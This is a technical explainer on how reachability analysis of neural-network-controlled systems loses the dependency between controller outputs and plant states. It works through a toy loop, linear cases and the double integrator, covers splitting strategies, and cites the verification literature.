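# Loss of dependency between neural controller outputs and plant states in reachability analysis

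## Neural controllers, plants and reachable sets

The loss of dependency between controller outputs and plant states is a source of error in reachability analysis, which is used to prove that a physical system (the plant) stays safe when a neural network controls it. Reachability methods compute a set containing every state the system can reach, then check whether that set includes any dangerous states. The error arises when a method bounds the network's possible outputs and then combines any output within those bounds with any state, although in the real system each state produces one particular output. Ignoring this dependency can make the computed set far larger than the true one, so the analysis may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

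Neural controllers are already common where failure has serious consequences. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots. A simpler example is adaptive cruise control, one of the test problems in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The car in front suddenly brakes, and a neural network sets the acceleration of the car behind. The tools have to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds.

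### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control, here the two cars. Its state x is the six numbers that describe it at one moment: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller outputs an action u, here an acceleration command.

A feed-forward neural network computes the action in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, treat the three usual choices:

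- ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone
- sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1
- tanh, (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1

The last layer often has no activation function. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons and takes five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed.

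At the start of each control step, a digital controller reads the plant's state and computes an action, which stays constant while the plant moves during that step. Engineers call this a zero-order hold, as do Shen and Chou (2026) in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. The cruise controller's control step lasts a tenth of a second, so five seconds take 50 steps.

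Between two readings the plant follows its own law of motion. For a continuous-time plant this is a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), with u fixed for the length of the step. For a discrete-time plant it is a difference equation, which gives the next state directly:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with uₖ = N(xₖ)

Here N is the function the network computes. Substituting the second equation into the first gives xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, N(xₖ)), where the state appears twice, once directly and once as the input to N. Both occurrences always have the same value. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from preserving this equality when computing with sets of states.

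### Reachable sets, and why exact ones are out of reach

Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so the analysis begins from an initial set. In the cruise problem the car in front starts somewhere between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the car behind between 10 and 11, with a small spread in both speeds. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at that time, starting anywhere in the initial set. In discrete time, with X₀ as the initial set, the definition is

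Xₖ₊₁ = { f(x, N(x)) : x in Xₖ }

Two kinds of requirement are common. An avoid property requires that no reachable set intersects the unsafe states, and a reach property requires that every trajectory enters a goal region by a deadline.

Simulation can be used to check either one, and it is good at finding failures, but it cannot rule them out. An engineer can run the system from a million starting states, but there are infinitely many others in between, and as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*, sampling cannot guarantee that no trajectory from the initial set hits an obstacle.

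Reachable sets cannot, in general, be computed exactly. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every neural-network control system, whether the loop ever reaches a given target set. In their proof, the plant takes the controller's action as its new state. The controller is a ReLU network that simulates one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose programs can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Running the control loop therefore runs the program, and deciding whether the loop reaches the "stop" line is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves. The proof needs only a single starting state and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

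That result concerns unlimited time, whereas the proofs people attempt in practice cover a fixed number of control steps. Even then, the exact set can be impractical to compute. With a ReLU network and a linear plant, the exact set after any fixed number of steps is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, so a program could list them in principle. In the worst case, according to Kochdumper and colleagues, one pass through a network with v neurons produces 2ᵛ convex pieces. For a ReLU network the size of the cruise controller, with 100 neurons, that is about 10³⁰ pieces in the first control step. Real networks usually stay well below the worst case, but the count multiplies from step to step. The differential equations of nonlinear plants often have no closed-form solution, so there may be no formula for the exact set even when the controller is simple.

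Practical methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the avoid property is proved. If it contains both safe and unsafe states, the result is "unknown", because the unsafe states may all be unreachable. Similarly, a reach property is proved if the whole set lies inside the goal region, but the result is "unknown" if only part of it does.

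Verification tools sometimes report a third result, "falsified", but they usually get it without using the over-approximation of the full reachable set. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the requirement, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof. The over-approximation proves a violation by itself if it lies wholly inside the unsafe region at some moment, or if it never touches the goal region up to the deadline. If it only partly overlaps the unsafe region, it proves neither safety nor a violation.

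A spacecraft docking problem from the same competition is an example of an "unknown" result. For 40 seconds, the craft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew so large over time that the tool could not verify the requirement. A lost dependency between state and action is only one possible cause of such growth.

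### Intervals, boxes and sums of sets

Computing with sets requires a way to store them. The simplest is the interval [a, b], which contains every number from a to b. A box has one interval per coordinate. For example, [90, 110] × [32, 32.2] is a box for the position and speed of the car in front.

A box needs only two numbers per coordinate, but it cannot represent a relation between coordinates. For example, the points (x, y) with y = 2x and x between 0 and 1 form a line segment. The smallest box around it is the rectangle [0, 1] × [0, 2], which also contains (0, 2) and (1, 0).

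Reachability tools add two sets using the Minkowski sum, written ⊕, which adds every element of the first set to every element of the second. For intervals, this means adding the lower ends and adding the upper ends, so [1, 2] ⊕ [10, 20] = [11, 22]. The result is exact when the two quantities are independent, such as a position and a random gust of wind. When one quantity determines the other, the sum can include results that never occur.

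### The standard loop of computation

Most tools for neural control systems follow the same scheme, which Wang and colleagues present as a generic algorithm. Let Rₖ be the computed set at control step k, where R₀ is the initial set.

1. Compute a set Uₖ that contains the network's output N(x) for every x in Rₖ.
2. Push the states in Rₖ and the actions in Uₖ through the plant for one control step, and enclose the result in a new set Rₖ₊₁.
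3. Repeat from the new set until the time horizon is over.

This is sound because if Rₖ contains every state the system can be in, then Uₖ contains every action the controller can output, and Rₖ₊₁ contains every state that can follow. Errors also propagate, because if Rₖ includes a state the system cannot reach, the analysis still includes that state's actions in Uₖ and its successors in Rₖ₊₁.

The second operation takes more work with a continuous-time plant. To represent the hold, Kochdumper and colleagues add the action to the state as variables whose rate of change is zero, then run an ordinary reachability method on the enlarged system. The tools also enclose the states between two readings, because a collision can happen partway through a control step. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) divides each control step into shorter time segments and computes one enclosure, called a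 flowpipe, for each.

Splitting the work this way is attractive because separate research communities have already spent years on bounding the outputs of neural networks and even longer on differential equations. Wang and colleagues note that a combined method needs no new technique from scratch, and that it is correct if both parts are.

The analysis can lose the dependency between state and action when it passes results from the first operation to the second. The plant analysis needs the pairs of state and action that can occur together, which are the pairs (x, N(x)), with one action for each state. The simplest method passes the two sets separately and allows every combination, the Cartesian product Rₖ × Uₖ. This product contains all the true pairs, so the proof remains valid, but it also contains many impossible ones. In the cruise problem, it can combine a short gap to the car in front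 with an acceleration command that the network gives only when the gap is long. The plant analysis then correctly computes where that combination would lead.

Several groups trace the loss of dependency to the conversion between set representations or tools. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, studied the combination of Taylor models (a polynomial plus an error interval) for plant states and zonotopes (a type of symmetric, flat-sided shape) for network values. Converting between the two loses dependency information in every control cycle, and the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes the same problem in chains of separate tools, where dependencies are lost at the switch from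 one tool to the next.

This scheme can be used without losing the dependency. Kochdumper and colleagues also combine a state set with an action set in every control step, but they describe both sets with shared variables, which preserve the link between each state and its action. The hand-over is also only one source of error. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) warns that fitting a new box around the reachable set at every step can by itself make the enclosure coarse. When a computed set is large, it may therefore be unclear how much of the excess comes from the hand-over and how much from the shapes.

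### A toy loop

A system small enough to work out by hand makes the two easier to separate. The plant has a single number as its state and adds the action to it:

x+ = x + u

where x+ is the state after one control step. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons. One computes ReLU(−x), the other computes ReLU(x), and the output layer combines them:

u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x)

For positive x, the first term is zero and the second gives −x/2. For negative x, the second term is zero and the first gives 0.5 · (−x), which is also −x/2. So the network computes u = −x/2 everywhere, although it contains two functions with a kink at zero.

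The initial set is the interval [−1, 1]. From x = 1, the controller outputs −0.5 and the next state is 0.5. From x = −0.6, it outputs 0.3 and the next state is −0.3. In general, x+ = x − x/2 = x/2, so each control step halves the distance to zero. The true next set is therefore [−0.5, 0.5]. Every point y in it comes from the starting state 2y, and no starting state leads outside it.

The exact set here is an interval, so a box can represent it without error, and any excess must come from the treatment of the network or from the hand-over. Later sections compute the same set by different methods. The first method bounds state and action separately and gives an interval three times too wide.

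## What is lost when the controller's outputs are bounded separately

The simplest way to analyse the toy loop, called decoupled analysis, is to find the smallest and largest actions the controller can output, then add every action in that range to every state. Its error appears after a single control step.

### The graph and the product

For a computed state set R, the pairs of state and action that can occur together form the graph of the controller over R:

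G = { (x, N(x)) : x in R }

Decoupled analysis replaces G with the product R × U, where U is the controller's output range. This adds pairs that match a state with an action the controller would output only in other states.

In the toy loop, R is [−1, 1] and N(x) = −x/2, so the graph is a straight line segment from (−1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). The output range is [−0.5, 0.5], and the product is the full rectangle that has this segment as a diagonal. The plant adds the two coordinates. Along the segment, the sum x + u equals x/2 and runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Over the rectangle, the sum is largest at the corner (1, 0.5) and smallest at the corner (−1, −0.5), so the computed next set is

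[−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]

This is three times as wide as the true next set and wider than the initial set, even though the real loop halves every state's distance to zero. Reaching 1.5 would require an output of 0.5 at x = 1, but the controller outputs 0.5 only at x = −1.

The output range in this calculation is exact. Even a crude method finds it: each hidden neuron outputs a number between 0 and 1, the output layer takes half of one minus half of the other, and the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A better network verifier therefore cannot improve the answer. More generally, any sound output range contains every action the network produces on R, so the next set from a decoupled analysis always contains

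{ f(x, N(y)) : x in R, y in R }

where x and y vary independently. A tighter verifier brings the result closer to this set but never below it. The true next set contains only the cases with y = x.

For some systems, the analysis can use the graph itself. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) show in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* that a hybrid zonotope, a set that can consist of many flat-sided pieces, can represent the graph of a ReLU network exactly. With a linear plant, they use it to compute the exact set of states from which the loop enters a given target in one step. The drawback is again the number of linear pieces, since an exact graph has to cover all of them. Many methods instead enclose the graph in a simpler shape that still follows its slope.

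### The dependency problem of interval arithmetic

The same error occurs in calculations that have nothing to do with controllers. Interval arithmetic bounds a formula by replacing each variable with an interval and then carrying out every operation on intervals. Take x − x, with x between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]

because it pairs the largest value of the first x with the smallest value of the second. This is the dependency problem. It can arise whenever a variable occurs more than once in a formula.

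Two ways of writing the same function can give different bounds. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) illustrates this with a function that includes the term (x₁ + x₂)², with both variables in [−1, 1]. In this form, the sum lies in [−2, 2] and its square in [0, 4], which is exact. Multiplied out, the term becomes x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², and interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [−2, 2] + [0, 1] = [−2, 4], although a square is never negative.

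The state also appears twice in the closed loop f(x, N(x)). In the toy loop, simplifying x − x/2 to x/2 before substituting the interval removes the problem. A network with hundreds of neurons has no short formula to simplify, so this is rarely possible.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* explains the loss by distinguishing symbols from their values. A symbol s₁ stands for one unknown number between −1 and 1, so s₁ − s₁ is 0. If each s₁ is first replaced by the interval [−1, 1], the difference becomes [−2, 2], because the intervals don't record that both came from the same unknown. The result is the same as for s₁ − s₂, where the two symbols are unrelated.

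Applied to the toy loop, this means writing the state as x = s₁ and the action as u = −0.5s₁. Their sum is 0.5s₁, and converting it to a set at the end gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Decoupled analysis makes the conversion too early. It passes the action to the plant as the interval [−0.5, 0.5], which is also the interval for 0.5s₂, where s₂ is a new and unrelated symbol. The plant analysis then has to bound s₁ + 0.5s₂, and the result is [−1.5, 1.5]. (Symbolic zonotopes, which carry the shared symbols through the whole loop, come later.)

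### How much is lost in a linear loop

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a linear loop with one state and one action. Let the plant be x+ = ax + bu and the controller be u = kx, with the state in an interval of width w.

Substituting the controller into the plant gives x+ = (a + bk)x, so the true next interval has width |a + bk|w. Decoupled analysis handles the two terms separately. The term ax covers an interval of width |a|w. The action covers an interval of width |k|w, so the term bu covers one of width |bk|w. The Minkowski sum adds the widths:

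- true width factor: |a + bk|
- decoupled width factor: |a| + |bk|

The two factors are equal if a and bk have the same sign, or if either is zero. If the signs are opposite, the decoupled factor is too large by twice the smaller of |a| and |bk|.

| a | bk | True factor | Decoupled factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.5 (toy loop) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
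| 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

When a and bk have opposite signs, the feedback counteracts the plant's own motion, which is often the reason for having a controller. If |a| is greater than 1, the plant moves away from zero by itself, and only a bk of the opposite sign can bring it back. Decoupled analysis is therefore least accurate for the controllers that stabilise an unstable plant. The decoupled factor is smallest at k = 0, where it equals |a|, so feedback never improves it, even when that feedback stabilises the plant.

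The error affects only the width of the next interval. If the current interval has midpoint c, both calculations put the next midpoint at (a + bk)c. Decoupled analysis can therefore show correctly that a controller moves a set of states towards a target, but miss that it also draws them closer together.

With several state coordinates and one action, the same comparison holds for each entry of the matrices. Let the plant be x+ = Ax + Bu and the controller u = Kx, and let the initial set be a box whose widths form the vector w. The smallest box around the true next set has widths |A + BK|w, where the absolute value is taken entry by entry. The decoupled calculation gives widths (|A| + |BK|)w. For a nonlinear network, the slope K varies across the state space, so the size of the loss varies too.

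### The controller as an adversary

Jafarpour and colleagues describe the decoupled approach as treating the neural network as an adversary. The computed set is the reachable set of a different system, in which an opponent sees the state and picks the most damaging action in the controller's output range. If the plant stays safe under this opponent, it also stays safe with the real controller. But the analysis does not capture the controller's stabilizing effect, because the opponent can use the same actions at the wrong states.

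They show how severe this can be with a plant that is stable even without control. It has two state coordinates and one action:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

The controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, which makes the state return to zero faster. The task is to find an invariant box around zero, one that no trajectory leaves once inside. At (0, q), the middle of the upper edge of the box [−p, p] × [−q, q], the controller outputs −3q, so x₂ changes at the rate −2q − 3q = −5q and the state moves back into the box. Decoupled analysis must also allow, at (0, q), the action 3q that the controller outputs at the opposite point (0, −q). The rate is then −2q + 3q = q, and the state leaves the box immediately.

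The same argument works for every p and q, so decoupled analysis cannot find an invariant box of any size. But substituting the controller into the plant shows that every box whose ratio p/q lies between 1/2 and 5/2 is invariant, including all squares. Decoupled analysis fails here even though the output range is exact, as in the toy loop, and the controller is not a neural network.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, make the same objection to bounding the actions first. They point out that, apart from pathological examples, a controller would not apply both its extreme actions at every state. A pathological example would presumably be a network whose output swings between its extremes many times within a small region, so that knowing the approximate state would do little to narrow down the action.

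Decoupling makes the analysis pessimistic, but the resulting safety proof holds for any controller whose actions stay within the computed ranges. It would still hold if an engineer retrained the network and the new outputs stayed within those ranges. Most applications don't need such a strong guarantee, and it is often unobtainable because the plant would actually be unsafe under the worst action in the range.

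### Early methods that worked this way

Decoupled analysis was a natural starting point because good tools for the plant already existed. The key problem in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) is therefore to bound the network's output. Their algorithm uses the standard loop, passing the output range and the current state set to an existing plant tool in every control step. This keeps the proof of soundness short.

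To bound the network's output, Xiang and Johnson divide the input set into small rectangular cells and bound each layer in turn with intervals. Common activation functions never decrease, so the bounds on a neuron's input translate directly into bounds on its output. The union of the results over all cells is the output range U. Smaller cells tighten U, but the algorithm then applies all of U to the whole state set, so the link between state and action is still lost. Splitting the input set this way would change nothing in the toy loop, because the range there is already exact.

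Xiang and Johnson tested the method on a linear plant with two state coordinates and a network with five hidden neurons. For a linear plant, the next set is AR ⊕ BU. Dividing each network input into 20 intervals instead of 5 gave visibly tighter sets, and the method proved that the system avoided an unsafe region for ten steps. This was an easy case for a decoupled analysis. The eigenvalues of A are about 0.46 and −0.64, so the plant settles without any control. Xiang and Johnson also chose the plant and the network weights at random, so the network had not learned to counteract the plant's motion.

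Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, use cells more effectively by dividing the state space itself, bounding the network's output over each cell, and combining those actions only with states in the same cell. The method still pairs every state in a cell with every action in that cell's bounds, but it no longer pairs states with actions from distant cells. The next reachable set consists of every cell that the plant could enter from a currently reachable one.

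The toy loop shows the difference. Divide [−1, 1] into n equal cells and analyse each one separately. Before rounding up to whole cells, the union of the results is

[−0.5 − 1/n, 0.5 + 1/n]

With one cell, the overall bound is still [−1.5, 1.5]. It shrinks to [−1, 1] with two cells, [−0.6, 0.6] with ten, and [−0.51, 0.51] with a hundred. The result for each cell is still three times too wide, but the excess becomes small as the cells get narrower.

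Julian and Kochenderfer tried this on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The controller can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. Using 341,523 cells, they proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting state. ReluVal, one of the network verifiers they used, found a total of 344,127 possible actions across all cells. Every cell has at least one action, so at most 2,604 cells, fewer than 1%, can have more than one. In every other cell the network outputs a single action, so the product of the cell and its output range is the same as the graph.

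This works particularly well because the actions are discrete. A controller with continuous outputs usually gives a range of actions even in a tiny cell. Some over-approximation also remained in the mountain car proof, partly because of the cells. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a disturbance to the acceleration, they could guarantee success only up to a disturbance of 0.25. In simulations with the worst disturbance, the car still reached the goal up to almost 0.5. They expected smaller cells to narrow the gap.

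The main obstacle is the number of cells. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine possible advisories to the pilot, Julian and Kochenderfer needed 3.65 million cells and 175 hours of processor time to bound the networks. Each additional state coordinate multiplies the count, so a grid with 100 intervals for each of the six numbers in the cruise-control problem would have 10¹² cells.

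In the aircraft example, the product is the right model for the pilot's acceleration. After some advisories, the method assumes that the pilot accelerates at between a quarter and a third of gravity. Unlike the controller's output, the exact acceleration is not a function of the state, so combining every acceleration in this range with every state in a cell adds no impossible pairs.

Later tools also combined existing components. NNV, a network verification tool from 2020, bounds ReLU controllers with star sets, another representation of flat-sided sets. It uses CORA for the nonlinear plant. Jafarpour and colleagues name NNV as an example of the approach that passes only the full output range to the plant. They say such methods are fast and apply to almost any network or plant. Julian and Kochenderfer likewise stress that their method accepts any network verifier and any architecture.

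*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) tests such a connection directly. It joins Flow*, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations, to Sherlock, which finds the output range of a ReLU network by optimisation. The example is TORA, a cart on a spring that is kept steady by a rotating weight. The system has four state coordinates, and its controller has 300 neurons and updates its action once a second. The initial box is only 0.01 wide in each coordinate, but with the output range alone, the computed set became so large after two control steps that Flow* could not continue. Replacing the range with a polynomial in the state plus an error interval allowed the analysis to run for more than 20 steps. The direct combination of the two tools also failed on all the paper's other benchmarks.

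Since Sherlock's ranges are close to exact, loose bounds on the network cannot be the main cause. Dutta and colleagues blame the wrapping effect, the growth that comes from enclosing a rotated or bent set in a simpler shape at each step. This explanation is compatible with a lost dependency, because replacing the controller's graph with the product of its input and output ranges also encloses a sloping set in a box, with the action as an extra coordinate.

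Their published numbers allow an estimate of how much a real network loses in one step. For a larger initial box, 0.1 wide in each coordinate, the fitted polynomial for the TORA controller is almost linear:

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

with an error of at most 0.018. Over this box the action varies by about 0.43, and nearly all of that variation follows from the state. The plant satisfies dx₄/dt = u, so after one second the new value of x₄ is the old value plus u. Adding the two as functions of the state changes the coefficient of x₄ from −2.1 to −1.1, and the result is about 0.33 wide. Adding them as separate intervals gives about 0.53, roughly 60% too much. An excess of that size in one coordinate probably does not explain the breakdown by itself. The other coordinates matter too, and so does the way the excess from one control step enters the next.

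## How the error grows from one control step to the next

Each control step starts from the set that the previous step produced, so any excess width carries over. In the toy loop, decoupled analysis multiplies the width by 1.5 at every step, while the true loop halves it. After ten steps the true set is about [−0.001, 0.001], and the computed set is about [−58, 58]. The ratio of the computed width to the true width triples at each step, so it reaches 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, after ten steps.

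The toy loop has only one state coordinate, so an interval is the only shape available. With more coordinates, we can choose shapes more flexible than a box, but for linear plants they do not prevent the error from growing.

### Why no set shape helps

Let the plant be x+ = Ax + Bu, with current state set X and controller output range U. Decoupled analysis computes the next state set as the Minkowski sum AX ⊕ BU. For any action u₀ in U, this sum contains AX + Bu₀, which is a copy of AX shifted by Bu₀. The computed set is therefore at least as wide as AX in every direction.

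The support function gives the exact amount. For a set S and a direction d, it is the largest value of d · x over all x in S, and adding its values for d and −d gives the width of S along d. Lecture slides from TU Wien list the two rules needed here: the support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of the support functions, and the support function of AX at d equals that of X at Aᵀd. It follows that

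width of AX ⊕ BU along d = (width of X along Aᵀd) + (width of U along Bᵀd)

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if the variation in the controller's actions has no effect along d. Feedback has to vary with the state to be useful, but in this formula any variation that has an effect along d adds width.

Repeating the argument shows that after k steps the computed set contains a shifted copy of AᵏX₀, where X₀ is the initial set. If A has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more, and X₀ has some width in every direction, these copies do not shrink to a point, so the computed sets don't either. Decoupled analysis therefore cannot prove that feedback contracts a plant that does not contract by itself. This holds for boxes, zonotopes and non-convex sets, even with a perfect network verifier, provided only that the analysis treats X as a single piece.

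### A worked example: the double integrator

The double integrator is an object that moves along a line, with its acceleration as the action. With a control step of one second, the plant is

position+ = position + speed + 0.5u
speed+ = speed + u

which corresponds to A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and B = [0.5, 1]. Everett and colleagues tested their Reach-LP method on this plant, with a network that imitates an optimising controller with limits on state and action. Without the limits, and with the same unit weights, the optimal controller is linear and the calculation is easy to do by hand: u = −Kx, with K = (0.4345, 1.0285). It minimises the sum of position², speed² and u² over all future steps.

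Both eigenvalues of A are 1, so the lower bound applies. In a decoupled analysis, the speed interval never becomes narrower than it was at the start, and the position interval widens by at least the initial width of the speed interval in every step. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses an initial set with positions from 2.5 to 3 and speeds from −0.25 to 0.25. After five steps from this set, any decoupled set is at least 3 wide in position. Under the linear controller, the true set after five steps is about 0.01 wide in position and 0.02 in speed, and it lies close to zero. Everett and colleagues use a goal box from −0.25 to 0.25 in both coordinates. The true set fits inside this box, but a decoupled analysis that starts from the whole initial set cannot prove it.

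To separate the sources of error, start instead from a box around zero with half-widths (1, 1) and compare three calculations:

- The true loop applies the matrix A − BK in every step. The table gives the half-widths of the smallest box around the exact set.
- Boxes that keep the relation also use A − BK, but fit a new box after every step. The half-widths h follow h+ = |A − BK|h.
- Decoupled boxes bound the action separately, so h+ = (|A| + |B||K|)h.

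| Step | True loop | Boxes that keep the relation | Decoupled boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1.27, 0.46) | (1.27, 0.46) | (2.73, 2.46) |
| 2 | (0.77, 0.54) | (1.22, 0.56) | (7.05, 6.18) |
| 3 | (0.34, 0.32) | (1.23, 0.55) | (17.9, 15.6) |
| 5 | (0.020, 0.044) | (1.23, 0.55) | (115, 100) |
| Long-run factor per step | 0.434 | 1.000 | 2.53 |

The last row is the spectral radius of each matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

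The first two columns differ because of the wrapping effect. The eigenvalues of A − BK are complex, so the true set rotates as it shrinks, by about 30 degrees per step in suitable coordinates. A box around the rotated set includes extra corners, and the next step rotates those corners too. The two columns agree after one step because the extra corners of the first new box don't affect the values until the next step.

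The factor of 1.000 is exact, because twice the position half-width plus the speed half-width stays constant from step to step, here at 3. This holds for every K whose first entry is between 0 and 2 and whose second is between 1 and 2, so modest retuning of the controller would not change the factor. The boxes stay bounded, but they can't be used to show that the system settles at zero.

The difference between the last two columns comes from the lost dependency, and a better shape would not reduce it. The initial set is symmetric about zero, so every decoupled set is too. If a set contains x, it also contains −x, where the controller outputs Kx. Decoupled analysis allows that action at x, which gives x+ = (A + BK)x, the original feedback with its sign reversed. All entries of A, B and K are nonnegative, so A + BK equals |A| + |B||K|. Starting at the corner (1, 1), the reversed feedback reaches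 (115, 100) after five steps, which is the corner of the decoupled box. Every decoupled analysis must therefore include that state, whatever shape it uses.

This matters because linear plants have a known remedy for the wrapping effect. Computing the exact sets takes a lot of computation because a polytope can have more than (2n)ᵈ⁻¹/√d corners after n steps in d dimensions, as Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006) show in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*. Enclosing the polytope in a simpler shape after every step limits the computation, but the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) describe a method that avoids both problems by transforming the initial set and the set of possible actions separately and adding the transformed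 action sets to a running total. The matrix never acts on that total, so the sets it transforms stay simple. A decoupled analysis of the double integrator could use this idea to remove all wrapping, but its set would still contain (115, 100).

Wrapping can be serious even when the initial set is tiny. In one example, *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) follows a single solution for 1,000 steps with interval arithmetic, so the intervals initially cover little more than rounding error. The calculation still needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times as many as double-precision numbers have.

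### What splitting the initial set buys

Splitting the initial set into cells reduced the error in the first step of the toy loop. With m parts per axis, each cell is 1/m as wide as the initial set. But in a linear loop, its width still grows by the same factor in every step, so splitting only delays the blow-up.

For the double integrator, m = 4 gives 16 cells and delays the blow-up by log 4 / log 2.53, or about 1.5 steps. After five steps, the union has half-widths of about (29, 25) instead of (115, 100). Delaying the blow-up by ten steps would take about 10,700 parts per axis, or 115 million cells.

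Splitting into the same 16 cells tightens the bounds much more if the analysis keeps the relation between state and action. The growth factor is then 1, so the improvement lasts. After five steps, the union has half-widths of about (0.32, 0.17), compared with (1.23, 0.55) without splitting.

Harapanahalli and colleagues proved a bound for nonlinear plants that has the same structure. They consider a method that tracks the lower and upper ends of a box in continuous time. Without disturbances, the distance between the ends of the box and a true trajectory at time t is at most

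eᶜᵗ · (initial distance) + ℓ · (eᶜᵗ − 1)/c · (error of the network bounds)

Here c is the rate at which the computed boxes expand, and ℓ measures how strongly the action affects the plant. Splitting reduces the initial distance, and rerunning the network verifier on each cell reduces the error of the network bounds. The rate c appears in an exponent, so it dominates over long times. If c is negative, the effect of the initial distance fades.

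They also give a simple upper estimate, c ≤ c₀ + ℓL, where c₀ is the plant's own expansion rate and L limits the steepness of the network bounds. The estimate rises with the controller's steepness whether or not the feedback stabilises the plant, much as the sum |a| + |bk| does in the linear case, though the actual rate can be lower.

Cells do not all need to be the same size. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) describes a guided way of splitting them. The method first simulates the system from random starting states, then repeatedly halves the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. It leaves a cell alone once its computed set no longer extends beyond them.

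Harapanahalli and colleagues instead split boxes during the analysis. Their algorithm estimates how wide a box will be at the end of a control step. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the start of that step and halves the box along every axis. They compared this with splitting the initial set uniformly, using the same bounding method, on the double integrator with a neural controller. Splitting during the analysis gave a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 seconds, compared with 0.0090 in 1.47 seconds for splitting the initial set. Both versions keep a linear relation between state and action, so the comparison isolates the effect of split timing.

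### Splitting again at every step

Each cell's image is at least as wide as the plant alone would make it, but this lower bound does not apply to the union of the cells, because the controller moves the images towards each other until they overlap. An analysis that splits only once follows these overlapping sets separately as they grow. An analysis that merges them and splits the union into new cells before the next step keeps the cells small.

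In the toy loop, let r be the half-width of the current set and δ the width of each new cell. The next half-width is r/2 + δ/2, where r/2 is the true contraction and δ/2 is the excess from the outermost cell. Over repeated steps, r approaches δ. With cells 0.1 wide, the computed set shrinks from [−1, 1] towards [−0.1, 0.1]. The analysis recovers the dependency between plant state and controller output only down to the size of one cell.

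Julian and Kochenderfer use a fixed grid in this way, and their analysis has the same limit. If a cell overlaps its own next reachable set, the analysis keeps that cell in every later set, even when the real system would leave it. In the mountain car problem, they therefore divided each such cell until the smaller cells no longer overlapped their own next sets. This produced many small cells at low speeds, where the position hardly changes in one step, at the bottom of the valley, where gravity has little effect, and on a stretch of hill where the engine barely overcomes gravity. A cell that contains a true resting point always overlaps its next set, however small the cell is, because the resting point leads to itself.

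As with any grid, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates. Althoff and colleagues note that computing only the regions the system reaches avoids some of this computation.

### How the error depends on the size of the set

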